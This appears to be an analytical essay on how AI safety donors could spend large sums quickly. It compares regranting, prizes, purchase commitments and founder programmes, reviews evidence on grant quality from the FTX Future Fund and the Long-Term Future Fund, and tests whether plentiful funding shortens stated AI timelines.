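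If a prize has no clear test, someone has to judge the entries, which takes up most of the time the prize would have saved. When Manifund ran an essay competition with first prizes of $500 plus a bonus, its organiser read the entries, filtered out the low-quality ones and got help with judging one category. Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* names twelve winners instead of the planned three. This worked well for a small competition, but judging entries for a prize worth millions would take much longer.

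### Advance purchase commitments

Donors can also promise to buy a product if someone makes it. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of child deaths. The vaccines had to meet agreed standards for safety and effectiveness. Participating manufacturers promised to supply poor countries at a low price for years, and in return donors paid extra for the early doses.

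By 2020, three vaccines had qualified and health workers had given them to more than 150 million children. One estimate is that this saved about 700,000 lives, although countries would probably have bought some vaccine anyway. The commitment paid out far more than most prizes do. Donors paid in proportion to doses delivered and didn't need to predict which company would succeed.

However, the first pneumococcal vaccine for children was already on sale in rich countries in 2000. The commitment mainly had to get companies to make enough of it at a price poor countries could afford. AI safety has few products at that stage and nothing comparable to a vaccine known to work.

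A purchase commitment might suit tools with clear technical standards, such as secure computing hardware or software that checks AI-written code. For example, donors could pay $5 million towards each AI company's purchase of a tool that passes an independent security test. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and the offer would fail if they didn't want the tool even at a discount. Purchase commitments work best when customers already want the product or the law requires it.

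Manufacturers must also believe the money will be there in several years. That is a problem for donors whose wealth depends on AI valuations, a group Chen suspects includes Tallinn as well as Moskovitz. Donors could set the full amount aside at the start in assets that don't depend on AI shares. This protects the manufacturers but ties up money the donors could otherwise spend immediately.

### Regranting

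Regranting means giving other people a budget and letting them choose the grants. On Manifund's regranting platform, grants are public and payment can take only days. Resolution will also use a small part of its $108 million to fund outside research. Companies can use the same approach. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, which funds researchers outside the company.

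Lightcone Commons lets donors see applications and most evaluations before they commit any money, and follow the recommendations of evaluators they trust. When several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. The platform charges donors a 5% fee. Part of that fee goes to evaluators, who each receive 2% of the money allocated to them, so an evaluator trusted with $10 million would earn $200,000. Earlier versions of the system have distributed over $100 million.

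Regranting could attract people who wouldn't take a full-time grantmaking job, but it doesn't necessarily use less judgement per dollar. A researcher who spends 100 hours giving away $1 million distributes $10,000 per hour, less than half the rate of Coefficient's technical team. Giving away $1 billion in $1 million budgets would take 1,000 regrantors, many of whom would probably be the senior researchers whom it would be most harmful to the field to distract.

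Independent decisions also make it easier for a harmful project to get funded. If ten regrantors independently consider the same bad project, and each has a 10% chance of approving it by mistake, the chance that at least one approves it is 65%. Regrantors may also favour their friends, or rely on the same few social networks as existing funders. Making grants public helps others notice these problems, but usually only after the money has been paid. A shared list of projects that funders consider harmful would help more, although some of their reasons may be too sensitive to publish.

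There is little public evidence on whether regrantors choose better projects than professional grantmakers. Earlier versions of Lightcone's system distributed $100 million, but that doesn't show that the money went to good projects. Lightcone's fee doesn't depend on how the projects turn out, although evaluators who recommend obviously poor ones may receive less to allocate next time.

### Recruiting founders

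Coefficient Giving's call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, compares AI safety with aviation and medicine, where separate institutions certify products, investigate accidents and watch for new dangers. Coefficient thinks AI needs similar institutions but that there aren't enough people to found them. To find founders, it is using talent scouts, paying bounties for successful referrals and contacting promising people itself.

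Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of funding:

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Test an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Start a very large project or expand a proven one |

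Promising applicants send a proposal and have a short pitch meeting, after which Coefficient tries to decide quickly. Grantees can ask for more money as soon as an idea goes well, even three months into a first grant. This suits short timelines because a founder can start small and grow without waiting a year to apply again.

Applications still take up people's time. If a one-year fellowship attracts 300 applicants who each spend a day applying, together they spend more time on applications than the winner spends on research. Joe Bak-Coleman gives this example in criticising the Laude Institute's Moonshots, a similar scheme for American scientists that gives eight teams $250,000 each and then has them compete for $10 million (Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*). Tailwind's larger grants make the waste less serious, but Coefficient doesn't expect to answer every submission.

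New organisations also need staff. At Forethought's cost per person, a $20 million seed grant pays for 21 people for three years, or 42 for 18 months. Spending ten such grants would take 210 to 420 people. Tailwind may be an efficient use of grantmakers' time, but it will relieve the wider shortage only if its founders bring in people from outside AI safety. Coefficient is interested in staff at AI companies and people who have already built organisations, which makes this more likely.

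Tailwind is too new to have results. An earlier programme, Catalyze Impact, helped launch 11 AI safety organisations, including groups that test long-running AI agents and develop tools for controlling AI systems. This shows that founders exist, but the number of launches is weak evidence of how useful the organisations will be. It would make sense for a donor who expects transformative AI in three years to back founders who can hire an existing team and to be stricter with those who need a year to find one.

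### How the options compare

| Option | Scale | Speed | Judgement needed | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very large grants | $160 million to one team | Six weeks to approve Resolution's grant | Little from grantmakers, a lot from research leaders | Better for established groups; Resolution has no results yet |
| Automated research | About $1,000 per search, plus chips; more for large models | Days | People to build benchmarks and check results | Good for measurable failures, weak for harder problems |
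| Political advocacy | Hundreds of millions per election | Weeks to months | A few good strategists, plus existing campaign firms | Weak; the AI industry did badly in 2026 |
| Prizes | Usually millions or tens of millions | One to ten years or more | Little if the test is clear, a lot otherwise | Mixed; some produce breakthroughs and some have no winner |
| Purchase commitments | $1.5 billion for vaccines | Several years | Experts to write a standard | Promising for vaccines, untested for AI safety |
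| Regranting | Over $100 million through Lightcone's earlier systems | Days to months | A lot, but spread over more people | Little on the quality of the grants |
| Founder recruitment | $200,000 to over $200 million per project | Months to launch, often years to grow | Little for a first pitch, a lot to hire and manage staff | Eleven launches from Catalyze; none yet from Tailwind |

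## Whether fast spending produces poor projects

A donor who combined very large grants, regranting and political campaigns could probably give away a billion dollars in a year. Critics of fast spending expect much of that money to go to poor projects. They have several reasons, and each has different implications for where the poor projects will turn up.

### Four ways quality can fall

A sensible funder backs the best projects first, so each further grant pays for something weaker. This happens even when everyone is honest and careful. If these diminishing returns are the main problem, new grants will achieve less per dollar than old ones, but existing grantees will do as well as before and the total good will keep rising.

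Plentiful funding can also change who applies. People who care little about AI safety may tailor proposals to what funders like to hear. Project quality would then fall even at a funder that made no more grants than before, and people who joined the field after funding became plentiful would do worse than those who joined earlier.

A funder in a hurry has less time to question applicants, so it may judge proposals by their polish and by who else has backed them. Even if applicants were as good as ever, well-known groups would then get more money than they could use, while unusual but promising ones went unfunded. Funders' scores would also be a poor guide to which projects succeeded.

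A large grant can even damage a good organisation by making it grow too fast. The organisation may hire badly or turn its best researchers into managers, and so do worse work than it did before the grant.

The remedies differ too. Donors who have little use for leftover money can accept weaker projects. Donors need background checks to deal with dishonest applicants, and more independent judges to stop funders copying one another. If a group might grow too fast, they can pay it in stages, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution.

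### When a lower average is fine

Suppose a funder backs 20 projects, and half succeed and do 10 points of good each. It then backs another 80, of which only 16 succeed. The last column below assumes that four of the failures do 50 points of harm each.

| | First 20 projects | All 100 | All 100, with four harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successes | 10 | 26 | 26 |
| Success rate | 50% | 26% | 26% |
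| Total good | 100 | 260 | 60 |
| Average per project | 5 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

Expanding cuts the success rate almost in half but more than doubles the total. With four harmful projects, the funder would have done better to stop at 20. The success rate is the same whether or not those four projects do harm, so an outsider who counted only successes couldn't tell whether expanding was a mistake. Expanding breaks even when each harmful project does 40 points of harm, four times the good that one success does.

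A similar disagreement came up in the comments on Linch Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023). Zhang was a volunteer and occasional contractor for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants to individuals and new projects. Austin Chen of Manifund imagined 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 points of good, four do 100 points of harm each and the rest do nothing. Funding all of them does a net 600 points of good. But if two projects do 1,000 points of good each and three do 1,000 points of harm each, funding everything does a net 1,000 points of harm.

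Austin Chen thought the first mix was closer to the truth, because the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm, and often look unpromising at first. The start-up investor Y Combinator had turned down Manifold, his prediction market company, before it became well known. Another commenter pointed out that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a bad grant might pay for combative outreach that turns people against the cause. The case for fast spending depends heavily on how often grants do serious harm, and neither commenter had data on this.

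### The FTX Future Fund

The closest thing to a real test is the Future Fund, which the FTX Foundation launched at the end of February 2022. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. It was also testing new ways to give money away, and AI was only one of its interests.

By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to the Future Fund's first public update. That is nearly a third of what Todd estimated the whole effective altruism movement had been giving in a year. The money went out in three ways:

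| Who found the project | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 |
| The fund's own staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |

By September the FTX Future Fund had committed more than $210 million, including more than $50 million from regrantors, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022).

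FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) describes a first group of 21 regrantors. By April there were more than 100, each with a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. Staff checked regrantors' recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours. One answer came in less than 24 hours, which let a law student turn down a law firm and work on biosecurity policy instead. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June.

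The open call lasted three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications. Staff decided on most of them within about two weeks, but funded only 4%. Even among applications the first reviewer scored 6 out of 10 or higher, they funded only 18%.

The fund's experience fits some of the predictions better than others. Most applicants to its open call had little interest in its goals, and many had stretched their projects to fit one of its topics. This is what one would expect if money attracts people with other aims. But staff could reject most of these applications quickly, and spent much of their time on borderline cases instead.

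There is also some evidence that fast funding goes to people the funders already know. Over half of the $132 million went to projects staff had found themselves, including $15 million for Longview and about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Staff had expected the best of these to mostly find funding anyway. They had hoped the open call would bring in start-up founders from outside the movement, and were disappointed. However, the call was open for three weeks, which is very little time for someone with a job to hear about a fund and plan a new organisation. One commenter who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter heard of the fund only in mid-April, after the call had closed.

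Regranting did better on this count. Staff said they wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects regrantors found, and that these projects seemed about as good as the fund's other grants. They would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion special weight. The other 20% comes to about $6 million. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call.

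The people who ran the fund reported all of this less than four months after it opened, before most projects had produced anything. They said it was too early to tell whether they had wasted much money. Only $20 million of the total went to AI, so even full results would be limited evidence of how well AI safety can absorb money.

### The warnings of 2022

Many people in effective altruism were uneasy about the new money that spring. Students could get free flights to conferences, free retreats and a salary for running a university group. Critics worried that outsiders would find this wasteful and self-serving, and that it would put off the kind of people the movement wanted. They also thought it would make the movement worse at noticing its own mistakes, because a student paid to promote an idea has little reason to look for flaws in it. Some organisers reportedly did so for the money even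 though they weren't convinced of the ideas.

Other critics were more worried about grifters, who pretend to share a donor's goals to get money or power. They expected grifters to take a growing share of the money until little was left, because grifters have reason to hide information, promote one another and push out colleagues who might expose them, and because honest people don't enjoy working with them. That would be worse than losing half the money, which would halve the movement's impact but be bearable.

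The evidence of grift was thin. It was mostly second-hand remarks about how easy it was to get free things, plus one grantee's admission that their project had little to do with the donor's stated goals. Sceptics replied that grantees must show results before they get a second grant, and that someone who wants to cheat donors could make more money elsewhere. One sceptic thought grift might reach a quarter of spending but not all of it. Grift is also hard to distinguish from honest grant-seeking, because an honest applicant with good social skills can beat a better researcher who lacks them.

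Defenders of the spending accepted most of these risks but thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little. In their example, a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000. Ninety-nine achieve nothing, but one reveals a way to spend $100 million that is 20% better than the funder's next best option. That discovery is worth $20 million, twice what the funder spent on the grants. The argument is sound if the funder stops paying for the other 99, so it supports small trials followed by strict renewal decisions much more than it supports large first grants.

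They also estimated that the movement had spent about $200 million to attract more than $30 billion, a return of 150 to one. The $30 billion figure relied heavily on FTX's paper wealth, which vanished about six months later. The critics had looked for dishonesty among the applicants rather than at FTX, where the fraud turned out to be.

### What the collapse hid

The Future Fund planned to review the quality of its regrants after the trial ended in the autumn, and was working on a standard way to estimate the value of all its grants. FTX went bankrupt in November, and nobody appears to have published a systematic assessment since.

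It would be hard to evaluate the Future Fund's grants now. If a grantee closed in 2023, the project may have been poor, or it may have been good and lost its funder. The groups that survived often did so because another donor stepped in, so their survival partly reflects that donor's judgement. SecureBio, for example, received $1.2 million from the Future Fund to hire key staff and was still operating in 2026. That is a good sign, but nobody can say how much credit the Future Fund deserves.

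The collapse also ruined a promising experiment. The fund had partly randomised who got their own budget and who could only recommend grants to staff. Comparing the two groups a few years later might have shown which arrangement found better projects. A commenter on the June update proposed comparing applications that barely got funded with those that barely missed, much as Jacob and Lefgren did for the NIH. But that comparison requires a funder that pays out its grants and lasts until the results are known.

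People were interested in this sort of checking from the start. The FTX Future Fund (2022) offered $5,000 for each new project idea it liked, with a one-week deadline. At one point the most popular entry on the forum was a proposal to evaluate past grants, although it was also the oldest and had had the most time to collect votes.

### Reviews of earlier grants

The Long-Term Future Fund's record is a little clearer. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked at 23 grants from two rounds, at least two years after the fund had made them:

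| Outcome | Grants | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%. In the table, 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations, and they received about 41% of the money. If every project with too little information had gone well, the rate would be 74%. The uncertainty is that large because Sempere relied on brief internet searches and contacted few of the grantees. Some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have unpublished or hard-to-find work. Sempere also left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

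Even clear successes are hard to value. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000 over the next two years. Sempere judged this better than expected, but couldn't tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor.

Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do much better than those who hadn't. This is mildly reassuring about fast spending, since funders can check a track record quickly. But a fund that backs only proven people will miss newcomers. Sempere at first found the low success rate disappointing, then noted that it might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few big successes.

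These were also small grants from a fund that wasn't growing quickly yet. It made 34 grants in 2020, worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it made 263, worth about $9.1 million. Applications roughly quadrupled, and the share it accepted rose from 16% to 30%. The fund may have lowered its standards, or it may have received better applications after it began taking them all year round.

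The fund is a good example of an organisation that grew too fast. Its managers worked part-time, usually for no more than ten hours a week. As applications increased, it began missing applicants' deadlines, and its average response time reached 54 days. The chair at the time saw no particular reason to think that the grants had got worse. But a former manager said that people with so little time relied on their personal networks, so applicants from effective altruism got money easily while promising strangers were more likely to miss out. This account matches the prediction about hurried funders quite closely.

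Growth also made the fund harder to assess. The fund stopped requiring detailed reports on its grants because its managers were too busy, and about 11% of the money it recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants it didn't disclose publicly.

In 2022 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published data on the forecasts its grantmakers include when recommending grants. Javier Prieto, who wrote the review, split the predictions into those above and below 50%. The results suggested overconfidence, but the gap was within the margin of error. Grantmakers usually scored their own predictions, and the scored predictions weren't a random sample. A grantmaker can also correctly predict that a project will publish three reports but misjudge whether anyone will need them.

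### MATS and OpenAI

Funders who defend small, speculative grants often mention Open Philanthropy's first $250,000 for MATS. If, hypothetically, only one in 40 grants of that size led to something similar, each success would cost $10 million, which still looks cheap for a programme that trains hundreds of researchers. The actual rate is unknown because nobody has published the number of similar grants that led nowhere.

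The Long-Term Future Fund also counts MATS among its best grants. Both funders may have helped, but a donor who adds up each funder's reported successes will count MATS twice. MATS also grew gradually, so it is better evidence for starting early and expanding what works than for giving an untested group a very large sum.

Open Philanthropy's most disputed AI grant was the $30 million over three years it gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, also joined OpenAI's board. The main aim was to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. Critics think the grant gave money and respectability to an organisation that went on to speed up the race to build powerful AI. Defenders can reply that $30 million is tiny compared with what OpenAI later raised from investors, and that the board seat was worth having.

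If the critics are right, this grant could have done enough harm to outweigh the good done by dozens of successful grants, as in the last column of the earlier example. But haste is a poor explanation for that harm. People still disagree about what OpenAI would have done without the grant, and another month of investigation in 2017 wouldn't have settled that. Slower grantmaking protects donors from errors that more checking could catch, but many of the most serious errors may not be of that kind.

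### How often grantmakers meet bad faith

Grantmakers describe outright deception as fairly rare, though they can only report the cases they noticed. One who worked at Coefficient for more than two years had expected it to be a bigger problem, but found that the vast majority of people were relatively honest. There were some grifters, and learning to spot them was part of the job.

Zhang's anonymised examples of what goes wrong include credible evidence that applicants had plagiarised, faked data or broken contracts. One academic presented a common line of research as new, which Zhang discovered only by consulting a scientist in a nearby field. Other applicants had received an earlier grant and never explained why nothing came of it. But the most common problem on the list was that the fund had paid for an applicant's work before and found the results mediocre. Zhang chose the examples partly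 because they were interesting, so they probably overstate how often applicants are dishonest.

Fast donors are especially likely to rely on approval that another funder never gave. Several told a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund that they had backed a project because they were sure the fund would, and they could pay sooner. The fund had already rejected some of those projects and had strong doubts about others. The donors could have avoided the mistake by asking the fund before they paid.

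More checking isn't always better. In another case, Zhang began investigating concerns about an applicant's history, then learned that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. As far as Zhang could tell later, none of the concerns came true.

### What nobody has measured

No published study compares the results of fast and slow grants. There is no public estimate of how much AI safety money goes to grifters or how many grants do harm, and no one has checked whether safety groups do worse work after a large grant than before. Coefficient's technical team believes that its impact per dollar held steady as it grew, but it was judging its own grants.

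Some of this silence is well meant. Sempere shared the full evaluations privately with the fund's managers but didn't publish them, because a bad review might be wrong or could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. Funders also keep quiet about rejections because they often rely on private information. These are good reasons not to name individuals, but a funder could still publish totals.

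AI safety funders also rarely write down in advance what would count as success. American homelessness programmes that apply for federal money are scored on specific results, such as how many of the promised apartments they provided. Research groups have no such obvious measure, but a funder could at least record what it hopes to see after a year and ask someone other than the grantmaker to check whether it happened.

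Comparing quick approvals with slow ones would be misleading, because funders decide the easiest cases fastest. A funder could avoid this problem by choosing at random among its borderline proposals, then asking independent judges to evaluate all of them two years later, including those it turned down. Choosing at random would do little to lower the quality of the funded projects, since the funder can't tell which borderline proposals are better. A donor who expects transformative AI in three years would have only one year left to use the results, so the study would have to start now.

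## Whether plentiful money inflates claims of urgency

The case for spending quickly depends on how soon transformative AI will arrive, and most donors have to rely on other people's estimates. If those people gain from saying "soon", donors may be acting on beliefs that their own money helped to create.

The hypothesis is that when funders hold more money than they can place, applicants gain by describing their work as urgent, funders gain a reason to spend quickly, and people with short timelines get more of the grants and jobs. The field's stated timelines would then become shorter than the evidence justifies, and the gap would grow as money became more plentiful. Critics have to show that the money makes AI safety groups sound more alarmed, not just that the groups sound alarmed.

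A funder with a backlog has an incentive to shorten its timelines, because it can then justify a lower funding bar and more grants. The hypothetical funder described earlier cut its bar from 3 points per million dollars to 1.5 once it thought there was an even chance that it would never use its savings. However, shorter timelines also leave a funder less time to spend the rest of its money, which makes the backlog look worse.

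### Lying, selection and drift

Money could produce this result in three ways, and each would leave different evidence.

Some people might lie to funders about how urgent the work is. If they did, they would give funders shorter timelines than they gave in anonymous surveys or used in planning their own lives, and the difference would grow when grants were easy to get. They would also prefer vague warnings to forecasts with specific dates that someone could check.

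Selection can raise the share of applicants who claim urgency even if everyone is honest. Suppose 1,000 people could work on AI safety, and 200 of them expect transformative AI within five years. If 40% of those 200 apply for grants but only 5% of the others do, the funder gets 80 applicants with short timelines and 40 with longer ones. Two thirds of the applicants then have short timelines, compared with a fifth of the original group. Nobody has changed their mind, so a survey that followed the same people over time would show no change in their timelines.

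More money can weaken selection for short timelines. If 80 of 120 applicants have short timelines, a funder that can afford only 40 grants and picks the most worried applicants will fund only people with short timelines. If it can fund all 120, their share of grantees falls to two thirds, but their number doubles to 80, so the public will hear from more of them.

In sincere drift, people join the field, spend time with worried colleagues and come to agree with them. They shorten their forecasts in private as well as in public. *Monetary and social incentives in longtermist careers* describes some of the pressures on people who work to protect the long-term future. These careers offer access to prominent thinkers, large funders and members-only offices, and newcomers may copy the priorities of people who joined earlier. Drift is hard to distinguish from learning, because experienced colleagues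 may have better evidence.

### The charge of a funded campaign

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in November 2025. As Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that a few billionaires had funded with $1 billion. His evidence included a poll in which 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Differences between the two countries' media, politics and economies could also explain that gap.

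Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and has spent years mapping groups that warn about AI. In 2025, Weiss-Blatt found that donors had spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI (human extinction or a comparable disaster). The largest donor was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Others included Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The total on Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map is nearly $3 billion.

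That is a plausible figure for the field's whole history, since the main funders' giving for 2025 and 2026 alone should come to about $2.1 billion. But it is a poor measure of a publicity campaign, because the groups on Weiss-Blatt's 2025 map include university labs and blogs as well as nonprofits, and spending on laboratory computing counts the same as spending on advertising.

A rival tally is much less reliable. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a report from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group. The group claims that a network centred on Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and that donors have publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The first figure almost certainly includes a lot of spending on other causes. The second exactly matches Transformer's estimate of what the Anthropic founders' pledges were worth in March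 2026, so it probably counts those pledges, although they aren't specifically for AI safety.

A stronger point against the donors is that some have invested in AI. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Investors who expect powerful AI soon will pay more for Anthropic's shares, so donors who hold shares could profit from the same belief that justifies their grants. This is less of a concern for Moskovitz because he moved his stake into a nonprofit.

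The critics have interests too, and money could lead people to play down the urgency as well as exaggerate it. By April 2026, Sacks had left the White House job and started an AI super PAC. Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Hashim and Irwin.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map are fragmented and that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs instead of extinction. If donors did try to buy public opinion, they don't seem to have persuaded most people to worry about extinction. Weiss-Blatt replies that the movement is top-down. Both could be right, because a few donors can fund hundreds of groups without coordinating what the groups say.

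### Forecasts from people who don't need the grants

Most AI researchers don't live on AI safety grants, and they have shortened their timelines too. AI Impacts asked them about "high-level machine intelligence", or unaided AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date by which they gave it a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

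The respondents had good reason to update their forecasts. As 80,000 Hours notes, the 2022 respondents expected AI to need about five more years to learn simple Python programming, but it could arguably do this by 2023. Their dates are still a poor guide to when advanced AI will arrive, because in the same survey they gave much later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task, although occupations consist of tasks. The change between surveys is more informative, since the same confusion probably affected both.

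A panel that follows the same people can rule out selection as the cause of a change. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes 264 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on political and economic questions) who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a scale where 7 is like the credit card and 8 is like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25, which is some evidence against the theory that a well-funded campaign was changing people's minds.

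Leaders of AI companies give some of the shortest timelines. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 (Gizmodo, *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*). 80,000 Hours points out that these leaders want to raise money and promote their work, but they also see new models first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. Their main incentive comes from investors, who have far more money than AI safety funders.

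Some grantees have publicly disputed urgent forecasts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Coefficient has granted Redwood more than $70 million, so disputing an urgent forecast doesn't rule out a large grant. This is only one case, though, and someone who doubts a 2027 date may still expect powerful AI by 2032.

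### A test by timing

If plentiful money makes people claim that AI will arrive sooner, timelines should shorten when funding rises and lengthen when it falls. The best individual records come from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which each thought there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), although it reconstructs some early dates from other forecasts. The table shows these dates alongside the surveys of AI researchers.

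| | Money for AI safety | AI researchers | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to 2021 | Before the surge | 2060 | 2050, then 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, before November | FTX's Future Fund arrives | 2060 | 2029 | 2050 |
| November 2022 to January 2024 | FTX collapses and other funders raise their standards | 2047 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | Coefficient has committed $168 million that year | No new survey | 2027 | 2032 |
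| November 2025 | Coefficient is doubling its commitments | No new survey | 2030 | 2035 |
| November 2026 | Main funders expect to triple their giving | No new survey | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey with a slightly different definition. The range in the last row covers all the forecasters who worked on the November 2026 update.

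Kokotajlo's date moved most in 2020, from 2050 to 2030, well before the Future Fund existed. The AI researchers' median was about the same in 2022 as in 2019, then dropped after FTX collapsed. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and explain the drop much better than funding does.

In 2025, Coefficient doubled its commitments while Kokotajlo and Lifland each added about three years to their forecasts, the opposite of what would happen if plentiful money inflated claims of urgency. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says OpenAI's first reasoning models made short timelines popular early that year, but wider opinion swung back in the second half.

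Forecasts of advanced AI moved earlier in 2026 as funding grew. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eight days before Anthropic's listing, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers by the end of 2027. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Three months earlier, a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model.

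The forecast relies on uncertain inputs. METR said the true speed-up could easily be from 1.3 to 3 times. Another method uses workers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which Lifland and colleagues admit may be too optimistic. They published quickly because the subject seemed urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. None of this suggests that they wanted a grant, but donors should check such a forecast before changing their spending because of it.

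Funding would have risen and forecasts shortened in 2026 even if neither affected the other. TNW points out that much of the new money comes from AI company shares. Progress in AI can therefore make donors richer and shorten forecasts at the same time. Periods when money and AI progress moved in different directions, such as the year after FTX failed, are better evidence of whether money affects forecasts.

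Lifland's record is only weak evidence that beliefs follow money after a delay. A one-year delay doesn't fit, because Lifland's date moved six years closer in 2024, after a year of scarce funding. A two-year delay fits quite well, since the 2023 shortage would then explain the longer timelines of 2025. But there are so few turning points that some delay was likely to fit by chance, and Lifland attributed the 2025 changes to corrections and new results from the group's models.

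Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened their forecasts just as grants were doubling, which is strong evidence against the claim that short timelines are mainly a story people tell to get money. It doesn't show that grant applicants are honest, because most of their proposals, unlike these forecasts, are private.

The test doesn't rule out selection, which can keep the field's timelines shorter than other people's even if both groups respond to the same news. In January 2026, Kokotajlo expected AGI around the end of 2030 and Lifland around 2035. A few months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The panel's definition required AI to beat professionals at the 90th percentile, which sounds easier than Kokotajlo and Lifland's standard of beating top experts, but it also required most of the panel to agree that AGI existed.

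That gap doesn't prove that the field is wrong. Epoch AI looked at forecasters with views typical of AI safety, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. It found that their predictions were about right on most 2025 benchmarks for AI research. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same group underestimated AI companies' revenue growth but overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Coefficient is a major funder of Epoch, so it partly funds the forecasts it relies on.

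There is only a little direct evidence of drift towards shorter timelines. Lifland's date moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, which Lifland attributes at least partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Plentiful funding probably encourages this drift by paying for shared offices and retreats, where people are less likely to meet someone who disagrees. But correcting for the drift can also lead to errors. In 2021, Lifland assumed that people in AI safety leaned towards short timelines and settled on 2060, which now looks much too late.

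### Urgent appeals and pleas of scarcity

Organisations also use urgency to recruit. Coefficient Giving introduces Project Tailwind, its search for founders, with the sentence "The world is not ready for transformative AI." In his May 2026 hiring post, Muehlhauser warned about a dangerous new model and claimed that unfilled jobs would leave millions of dollars idle.

These appeals may be sincere and still mislead people about their chances of being hired. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Scott Alexander complained that organisations plead for people, then reject thousands of very smart applicants. He had mostly stopped urging suitable friends to apply. Another commenter pointed out that every grantmaker Coefficient had hired straight from university had studied at Harvard or Oxford.

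Each extra applicant gives a recruiter a slightly better choice, and the applicant spends more time on the application than the recruiter does. So recruiters have reason to make the need sound broader than it is, even with no money at stake. They could correct this by stating how many people applied last time and what the successful applicants had already done.

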